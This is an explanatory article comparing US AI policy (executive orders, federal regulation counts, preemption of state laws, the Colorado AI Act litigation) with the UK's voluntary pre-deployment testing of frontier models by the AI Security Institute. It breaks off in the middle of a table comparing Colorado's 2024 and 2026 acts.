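# US and UK approaches to AI policy: federal rules and preemption compared with pre-deployment testing

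## What are the two approaches?

Since 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom have been working out how to deal with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they have focused on different tools. The main dispute in the US is over which rules federal agencies should make for AI and whether the federal government can override state AI laws. The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose specialists test leading AI models for dangerous abilities, often before public release and always with the consent of the companies that make them.

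The United States and Britain both test AI models, so the common contrast between American law and British testing is only partly right. The United States has no general AI statute, and most of its binding law written specifically for AI comes from the states. The federal government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. British testing has no force of law, but Britain is considering legal powers.

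### Statutes, rules, orders and agreements

Statutes are laws passed by Congress, normally with the president's signature, or by a state legislature for its own state. Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, identifies it as the only law in the country that requires AI developers to have their safety practices independently audited.

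Statutes in the United Kingdom are acts of Parliament. An act begins as a bill, which normally becomes law only after both Houses approve it and the monarch assents. Several British acts apply to AI although Parliament did not write them for it. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), a survey by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, lists the Data Protection Act 2018, the Equality Act 2010 and the Online Safety Act among them. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that Britain still has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models.

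A federal rule is a binding regulation that a federal agency issues under a power Congress has given it, often to fill in details that a statute leaves open. The agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final text. A court can strike the rule down if it goes beyond what the statute allows.

The British counterpart is secondary legislation. An act gives ministers the power to make regulations, usually in a document called a statutory instrument, and sets how much say Parliament keeps. A typical example, unrelated to AI, is an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). It would require a minister to set the terms of a referendum by statutory instrument, but only after both Houses had approved a draft. The government wants to use this two-stage method for AI. In October 2026 ministers proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security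 and Resilience Bill, which tightens cyber-security duties for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow. Even if the amendment becomes law, much of what it requires will depend on later regulations.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. It has force only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president authority. It can direct how an agency uses its existing powers, but it cannot give the agency new ones or repeal a state law. Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, is a typical example. It directed agencies to review the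 policies adopted under President Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked three days earlier, and to undo those that hindered the new administration's aims.

Britain has no close equivalent, mainly because it has less need of one. Ministers direct their own departments and can set up a new body by announcing it and funding it. They created AISI this way, without an act of Parliament. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, used the same freedom to create an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). But a body created this way has no legal powers over anyone outside government, and later ministers can close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

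Either government can make a voluntary agreement with any willing company without needing legal powers. The company agrees to do something, such as giving the government access to a model, and normally breaks no law if it later stops. In return, it gets expert scrutiny of its product and stays on good terms with a government that might otherwise legislate. AISI works on this basis. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on developers' goodwill.

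British ministers have therefore tended to make requests of developers. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told them in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The MPs' committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in the British framework, so a company that ignored this advice would have faced little legal risk for doing so.

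### Why preemption is an American question

US states have law-making powers that do not come from Congress, so they can pass their own AI laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts over 1,200 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. A company that sells the same product across the country may therefore have to meet many sets of obligations, which is the main practical complaint behind the campaign to override state law. The count probably overstates the difficulty for the largest developers. California's law on transparency, New York's on incident reporting and Illinois's on audits share definitions and scope, so a developer could meet all three with one compliance programme.

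Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Courts also sometimes find that a federal statute preempts a state law without saying so, for instance because nobody could obey both. A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency enough power. An executive order cannot do this by itself, so President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 instead puts pressure on the states, including through the possible loss of federal funding.

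People who say they favour a national standard for AI may have quite different laws in mind, because federal laws also vary in how much state law they displace. With floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum that displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in place. Under the federal minimum wage, for example, a state may require employers to pay more but cannot let them pay less. Congress can instead set a single standard that no state may exceed. It can also forbid states to regulate a subject while setting no federal standard. Critics of preemption fear this version most because it would leave nothing in place of the laws it removed.

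Federal preemption has no real parallel in the United Kingdom, where Parliament is sovereign, meaning it can make or repeal any law and no court can strike down its acts. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own legislatures, but these hold their powers under acts of the UK Parliament, which has kept the right to legislate for the whole country. By convention, Parliament does not normally legislate on matters it has handed over unless the legislature concerned consents, but the courts do not enforce this convention. A British government could therefore override a Scottish AI law with a majority at Westminster, without having to persuade a judge that Parliament had the power.

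Parliamentary sovereignty also limits who can regulate AI when the national legislature does not. In the US, fifty state legislatures can legislate when Congress fails to, and several have. Britain has no second tier of legislatures with comparable reach, so without new laws from Parliament it has only general statutes, existing regulators and whatever companies will agree to. The British government at first chose to rely on these. Its white paper of March 2023, as IAPP summarises it, proposed no new AI regulator and left existing ones to apply five non-binding principles, such as fairness and accountability, in their own sectors.

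The case for adding a testing institute is that law achieves little when the state does not understand what it is regulating. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, used the history of factory regulation to argue this. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the early factories, but they had little effect because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports the claim that expertise matters, but it fits AISI less well than Narayan suggests. The factory inspectors had an act of Parliament behind them and a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI has expertise but no right of entry.

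### Frontier models and pre-deployment evaluation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do varied tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting a letter. A program that only reads X-rays would not count, even if it reads them very well. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is an example of a frontier model. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) named it among the latest models that AISI was evaluating in October 2026.

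The frontier moves as the technology does, and a model leaves it when enough others have overtaken it. This makes "frontier model" hard to define in law, and testers also need a way to decide in advance which models to test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described the computing power used to train a model as one rough guide, since more computing power tends to produce greater ability. AISI acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk.

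Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before release. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests. One simple test for a dangerous ability is the "capture the flag" exercise, which AISI borrowed from the training of human security experts. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a computer system and instruct the model to find it. If the model breaks in and returns the flag, it has shown a particular hacking skill.

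The main advantage of testing before release is that the developer can still repair a weakness, delay the model or restrict who may use it. This matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set in training that make the model work) and the developer cannot recall the copies. However, a pre-deployment evaluation is not a licence. The AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too new for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and described them as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

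### Two institutes in different positions

Britain and the United States began with nearly the same approach. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, bringing together governments, companies and researchers. Representatives of more than 25 territories, including the United States, China and the European Union, signed a declaration on the safe development of frontier AI. That month, Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within NIST. The two countries later signed a memorandum of understanding and began to work on joint tests.

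The British and American AI safety institutes have both since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept its initials. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Older documents that mention "the AI Safety Institute" may mean either.

The two countries differ most in where the developers are based. Most frontier firms are American, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the majority of the most advanced models come from companies headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is headquartered in London, but an American company owns it. When the US government tests a frontier model, the developer is usually a domestic firm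 that it can regulate and buys from, whereas the UK's AISI mostly tests models made abroad. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a foreign developer can respond by selling it there later or not at all.

There is some evidence for that risk. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece against the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. The figure for the European Union, which has a general AI law, was 11%. The gap is modest, and Britain had delays without such a law, so the numbers are weak evidence about what a British testing requirement would do.

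The US government can also affect British access directly. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to hold back new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days. Ministers have since drawn opposite lessons from this dependence. On Smith's reading, the October amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Yet on 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on independent testing. He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it made rules alone, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports.

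### Timeline

The GW Regulatory Studies Center is the source for the American votes, orders and bills below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit and founds AISI; the US announces its own AI Safety Institute. |
| 14 February 2025 | AISI changes its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI. |
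| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove preemption of state AI laws from a large budget bill. |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws. |
| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish a draft federal AI bill. |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts its law on independent safety audits. |
| September 2026 | The White House asks developers to withhold new models from AISI; access returns after 17 days. |
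| 19 October 2026 | The British government tables its AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. |
| 18 November 2026 | A Commons committee calls for statutory powers over access to frontier models. |
| 6 December 2026 | The Business Secretary rejects a law requiring independent tests. |

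## How many AI rules has the US federal government made?

The US federal government issued 142 AI-related regulations between 2023 and 2025, according to the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). There were 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. HAI's count includes rules and executive orders that merely mention AI. The US has no general AI statute, and few of the regulations HAI describes place a duty on the developer of a frontier model. Two federal measures dealt with such models directly, but President Trump revoked one in January 2025 and his Commerce Department abandoned the other that May.

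### How Stanford makes the count

Stanford HAI counts federal AI regulations by searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which publishes documents from more than 436 agencies. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counts 25 regulations from 21 agencies in 2023, up from one regulation in 2016. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 59 from 42 agencies in 2024. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the most that year, with 14. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the main public health insurance programmes, and the Commerce Department issued seven each.

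Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 58 for 2025. Its appendix describes the keyword search in the same terms as the year before, so the method had not changed. The Executive Office of the President, the source of executive orders, accounted for 28 of the 58. It can have issued no more than seven in 2024, because HAI would otherwise have named it among the three largest sources. So although the overall total was flat, the number from all other bodies fell by more than 40%, from at least 52 to 30, in a year when the president was telling agencies to regulate less.

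The agency figures count a rule from two agencies once for each, and the Federal Register treats a department and its parts as separate agencies. For example, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services are part of the health department, so a single rule on hospital payments can add to both totals. The rise from 21 agencies to 42 suggests that interest in AI was spreading through the government, but the counts overstate the number of independent regulators involved.

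A bigger problem is that HAI uses the word "regulation" loosely. Its count includes executive orders, as well as policy statements and guidance that explain existing law without adding to it. In the 2024 edition, HAI graded each document by how much of it concerned AI. Of the 25 documents from 2023, only four were entirely about AI, seven discussed it meaningfully, and 14 mentioned it in passing. The 2025 and 2026 editions break the totals down by agency instead, so readers cannot tell how many of the 117 later documents mention AI only in passing.

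The search also misses rules that refer to "algorithms" or "automated decisions" but never to artificial intelligence, and general rules that apply to AI without naming it, such as a ban on misleading advertising. HAI counts what the government issues each year without subtracting what it later withdraws.

### What the counted measures require

Across the three editions, HAI picks out 14 of the counted measures for description. These five come from different agencies and years:

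| Measure | Who it applies to | What it requires | Bearing on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office registration guidance (2023) | People registering works that contain AI-generated material | Follow the office's clarified registration practices | None |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule on cyber-security disclosure (2023) | Public companies | Disclose cyber incidents and how they manage cyber risk | None |
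| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular on algorithmic scores (2024) | Employers | Follow credit-reporting law when using such scores, including getting a worker's consent before obtaining a report | None |
| Treasury rule on foreign investment (2024) | American investors | Report certain deals with AI, chip and quantum computing firms in "countries of concern", and avoid prohibited ones | Indirect: it can limit funding for foreign developers |
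| Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (2025) | Exporters of advanced chips and model weights | Obtain a licence for certain exports | Direct, but the government dropped it |

None of the first four governs how developers build, test or release models. The copyright guidance and the employment circular mostly explain how existing law applies to AI. The Federal Election Commission did the same in 2024 in a statement on AI-generated campaign material. It reaffirmed that election law is "technology neutral", meaning that the law covers certain kinds of misrepresentation whether or not someone used AI to produce them.

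The Diffusion rule is the only one of the 14 that restricted frontier models themselves. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, revised its licensing requirements for advanced chips and added a control on model weights (a model's parameters). The new control covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the parameters private. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the controls as aimed at frontier models and the computing power needed to create them.

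The government's reasons concerned foreign rivals. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published with the rule, cited the use of AI in offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. It also argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The rule therefore dealt with who could hold a powerful model abroad and did not provide for checking whether a model was safe to release at home. Its control on weights did not cover open-weight models.

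Exporters never had to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days before most of the requirements applied. The reasons behind the rule may have carried weight with Trump officials, as Gibson Dunn expected, but the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). HAI still lists the rule among the regulations of 2025.

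### Executive Order 14110 and what replaced it

The other measure aimed at frontier models was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* called it the most notable American AI policy initiative of that year. The order directed agencies to work on privacy, civil rights, the effects of AI on jobs, and watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it). It also required the developers of the most advanced models to report to the government.

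Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights. They also had to hand over the results of "red-team" safety tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

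Developers had to disclose their test results to officials, but they did not have to reach any particular score or wait for official approval before releasing a model. This American duty had legal force, which British testing lacks, but it gave officials the companies' own results, whereas AISI's staff run tests themselves.

The duty was also easy to remove. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have set up regular reporting, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

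Its replacement, Executive Order 14179, made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to it. It did not create a new reporting duty. Besides the review of Biden-era policies, it required the White House's budget office to revise its AI guidance and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, together with three more executive orders on data centres, exports and government procurement. The keyword search counts all these orders as AI-related regulations, so an order to remove rules raises the total as much as one to impose them.

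Some of the work associated with Biden's order survived. The testing institute inside NIST continued and became CAISI. The health department's rule on AI in medical software, known as HTI-1, also stayed in place. Holland & Knight's *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation* lists the rule among the steps the department took to comply with the order, alongside a task force and a programme for tracking harm from AI in healthcare. But the department's health technology office, ONC, proposed the rule in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the order, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The rule was part of an existing certification programme for health software, so revoking the order did not repeal it.

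A later administration can undo a rule like this, but it has to go through the rule-making process again. In December 2025, the health department announced a proposal called HTI-5, which it presented as part of the president's deregulation programme (HHS, 2025). The public had 60 days to comment. Trump had needed only a signature to end the reporting duty for frontier developers.

### Federal laws and state laws

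Congress has made far fewer AI rules than the agencies. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related federal laws from 2016 to 2025, which is still more than any other country in the G20 group of large economies. South Korea came second with 17, and the United Kingdom had six.

HAI changed how it compiles these figures for the 2026 edition, working with Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks digital legislation. The group's automated browser searches official websites for "artificial intelligence" and related terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithm". A language model then sorts the results, and HAI's staff check the final list by hand. The 2025 edition searched only for "artificial intelligence" in the laws of 116 places, so the national totals in the two editions are not comparable, but the totals for federal regulations are.

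HAI cautions that its totals may understate how much legislatures have done, because it counts a large bill with several AI provisions as one law. It adds that the number of laws does not measure their significance, since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. For example, the gap between 25 American laws and six British ones is not much of a guide to policy on frontier models, because neither Congress nor Parliament has passed a general law on their safety.

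The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, counts as a federal AI rule, but its scope is narrow. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a report. The act places clear duties on the people who publish these images and the platforms that host them, but it does not require the company that made the image-generating model to test or change it.

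Congress has passed few laws on AI, but its interest in the subject has grown. HAI found that 102 witnesses appeared at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, up from five in 2017. Industry witnesses made up 13% of the total in the Congress that began in 2017 and 37% in the one that began in 2025, when they were the largest group.

State legislatures have passed far more AI laws than Congress. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) reports 49 AI-related state laws in 2023 and 131 in 2024, and the 2026 edition reports 150 in 2025. The 2025 total is six times the number Congress had passed in ten years. California passed the most that year, with 20, followed by Texas with 12 and New York with 10. HAI finds state laws mainly by searching for "artificial intelligence" in their final text, and it expects this to capture only part of what the states have done.

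The state total mixes very different laws, as the federal one does. Utah's law on mental health chatbots requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars their operators from selling users' health data. Montana's "right to compute" law counts as an AI law because it covers AI tools, but its main purpose is to limit the government's power to restrict the use of computing resources. Texas passed a broad-sounding act on responsible AI after removing most of the duties on private companies from the original bill. Only a few state laws, including California's SB 53, deal with the safety practices of frontier developers.

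### What sector rules can and cannot reach

The case for sector rules is that existing agencies know their fields and already have power over the companies in them. HTI-1 is probably the best example. It applies to software that helps doctors make decisions, such as programs that predict which patients are likely to deteriorate. Developers of certified software must let certain users see how a tool should be used, its known risks and how the developer maintains it, Healthcare Dive reported. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, the aim is to let clinicians judge whether an algorithm is fair, valid and suitable for their patients. A general AI regulator would need to learn a lot about medicine before it could write such a rule or notice that a company had broken it.

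The rule also reaches most of the American health system, since more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software. The certification programme is voluntary (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A developer could avoid the new duties by giving up certification, but that would be costly because nearly every hospital uses certified products. An agency that knows its sector can use such commercial pressure even when it cannot compel a company directly.

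Sector agencies can also often act without waiting for Congress, which is an advantage because Congress rarely legislates on AI. The employment circular applied a law on credit reports to algorithmic scores, and the election commission applied an old ban on misrepresentation to AI-generated material. Federal agencies have therefore made binding rules about AI, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center goes slightly too far when it writes of an "absence of hard law at the federal level". But there is no binding federal law on how companies develop and release frontier models.

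More sector rules would not necessarily fill that gap. Sector agencies mostly deal with a product once it has a particular use, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants. A frontier model has no single use, and some of its most dangerous abilities do not fall within any one agency's field. For example, the same model that drafts letters for a bank could also help someone build a biological weapon. HTI-1 may require a hospital's software supplier to explain its product, but it gives the health department no general power to examine the model before release.

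European figures also suggest that the number of AI rules is a poor measure of how tightly a government controls AI. HAI ran a similar keyword search on European Union law and found that the number of AI-related regulations peaked at 46 in 2021, fell to 22 in 2022 and rose to 32 in 2023. The 2022 drop came while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, which became law in 2024 and matters more for AI developers than any of the regulations counted.

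A sector rule can be useful without covering the development of AI models. Under the US rule on cyber-security disclosure, if a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a public company's computers, the company may have to tell its investors about the attack and explain how it manages such risks. But the rule does not require the model's developer to find out before release whether the model could carry out the attack.

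## Can a president override state AI laws?

A president cannot override state AI laws alone, but can ask Congress to override them, have government lawyers challenge them in court, and direct agencies to use their existing powers, including control over grants. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 does all three. By late November 2026, no court had ruled on the legal theories behind the order, but Colorado, the only state it singles out, had replaced its AI law with a narrower one. Other states had continued to pass new AI laws.

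### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, lists what prevails over state law: the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties. A court hearing a preemption claim therefore starts by looking for a valid federal law. If it finds one, it asks whether Congress meant that law to displace the state's.

The easiest case is express preemption, where Congress states in a federal law that the law overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. Judges then only have to decide which state laws the wording covers.

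Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room to add their own rules. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, so a state cannot set its own radiation standards for reactors. It can still refuse a new plant on economic grounds.

Conflict preemption comes in two forms. In the first, a company cannot obey both state and federal law. The Supreme Court found this conflict for generic drug makers in 2011, because state law required stronger warning labels while federal law required the labels to match those of the brand-name drug. In the second, a company could obey both, but the state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose. In 2000 the court blocked a claim that a carmaker should have fitted an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among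 several kinds of restraint.

Express and field preemption are currently little help against state AI laws. Without a general federal AI statute, there is no preemption clause to apply and no field that federal law occupies. The administration has to find a conflict between a state law and an older federal law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

The presumption against preemption makes state AI laws harder to override. In areas that states have traditionally governed, courts assume that Congress did not intend to displace state law unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose", as the Supreme Court put it in 1947. Consumer protection is one of those areas, and many state AI laws are consumer protection laws. Since 2016 the court has not applied the presumption where Congress has written an express preemption clause. The presumption therefore helps states most where Congress has been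 silent, as it has been on AI.

The federal government also cannot require a state to pass a law or make state officials run a federal programme. The Supreme Court derives this rule against commandeering from the Tenth Amendment. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the court applied the rule to orders not to legislate, and struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. Congress can still preempt state law by regulating private parties. For instance, it could give AI developers a federal right to be free of certain state duties, but it could not forbid state legislators to vote for an AI bill.

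The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. It does not list executive orders, so an order can displace state law only when it rests on a power the president already has. The Supreme Court accepted one such order in 1974, in a case about labour relations within the federal government. Congress has given the president no comparable power over state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 seems to reflect this limit. The text published by the Federal Register (2025) directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. If Colorado sued a company under its AI law, the company could not use the order as a defence.

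### What the order asked each agency to do

The order gives separate tasks to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the president's advisers and two independent commissions. The commissions are the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

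| Who | Task | Due | Legal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | State laws breach the Constitution or conflict with existing federal law |
| Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | None needed, since the list does not bind the states |
| Commerce Department | Set conditions on remaining broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | The federal government can attach conditions to its money |
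| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on discretionary grants | No date | The same |
| FCC | Open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list appears | A valid agency rule can preempt state law |
| FTC | Explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Conflict preemption |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law | No date | Express preemption by Congress |

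Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a trade-press review from 29 November, identifies an executive order, a framework for legislation and a proposed agency statement as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. None of these is a statute, and the review does not include an FCC standard among them.

The Justice Department met its deadline for setting up the task force. *Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026), a commentary by two lawyers at the firm Seyfarth Shaw, reports that the attorney general created it on 9 January 2026. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. But that conflict is not a legal ground that a judge will accept, so the department needs another.

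The order suggests challenging state AI laws on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms affected were in other states. An AI developer would likewise need to show more than the expense of changing a product to sell it in California.

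Other parts of the order depend on the Commerce Department's list. The department can refer listed laws to the task force and use the list to decide which states lose broadband money, and publishing the list starts the countdown to the FCC's deadline. At a minimum, the list must include laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free speech protections. The second category could include transparency rules for frontier developers, depending on how the department reads the First Amendment. A listed state law remains in force unless a court blocks it, Congress preempts it or the state repeals it.

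The threat to broadband funding concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet to places without it. The order tells the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building the networks.

Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but the Supreme Court has required them to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. To establish that connection, the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws would undermine broadband projects. The larger problem is that Congress controls spending and did not mention state AI laws when it created BEAD. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled against Trump's attempt to withhold grants from cities that limited their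 cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised that condition.

For other grants, the order suggests that a state could keep its AI law and still receive the money if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant. Such an agreement could achieve much of what preemption does without any change in the law, because a state that needs the money might sign rather than spend years in court.

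The FCC's task is to consider a national standard for what AI developers must report and disclose. An FCC rule can preempt state law only on subjects that Congress has placed within the commission's powers, which concern communications, and an AI model is not obviously a communications service. In 2019 a federal appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to bar all state rules on net neutrality (equal treatment of internet traffic) because the commission could not identify a power to do so. Its authority over AI models looks even weaker. Within a week of the order, several state attorneys general and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had objected to an earlier FCC proceeding about obstacles to building broadband networks. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes that proceeding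 as an attempt to preempt state AI policy.

The president's advisers had to draft a recommendation for Congress, and the White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The order barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most matters concerning data centres and computing infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI.

These exemptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). It did so through a statement of interest, which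 lets the federal government give its view in a case without becoming a party.

### What Colorado required, and who sued

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt mainly with discrimination. It applied to "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people, such as decisions on hiring, housing, lending and insurance. The most prominent fight over state AI law has therefore had little to do with the dangers that frontier model testers look for, such as help with hacking or biological weapons.

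The act required developers of these systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* explains. Businesses that used the systems, known as deployers, had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. An employer that used software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to check whether the rankings put women or older people at an unlawful disadvantage. Companies that followed a recognised risk-management standard received some legal protection.

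xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the act took effect. It brought six constitutional claims, mainly under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally under the law. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", like writing, and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and its models' standing instructions to suit the state's views.

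The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that Colorado's act violated the Equal Protection Clause. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another, and that it excused some discrimination intended to promote diversity. In the department's view, companies could comply only by treating people differently because of their race or sex.

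Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. Neither of the department's complaints depended on preemption. If the department had won, the court would have struck down the act for violating the Constitution, which it could have done without the order. The order provided lawyers for the challenge and made it a political priority.

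The legislature acted before the court considered these arguments. On the day the department intervened, it joined xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in asking for a pause. According to their motion, quoted by StateScoop (2026), Weiser did not intend to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed to the pause on 27 April without deciding whether the act was constitutional. MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law approved* (2026) reports his reasoning that a pause would save costs, promote efficiency and harm nobody.

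The order prevented enforcement of the Colorado act after the state had offered to hold off, though some accounts describe it as a court blocking the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also protected companies from later penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

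### The narrower replacement

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It removes the central duty to prevent discrimination and mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them object.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
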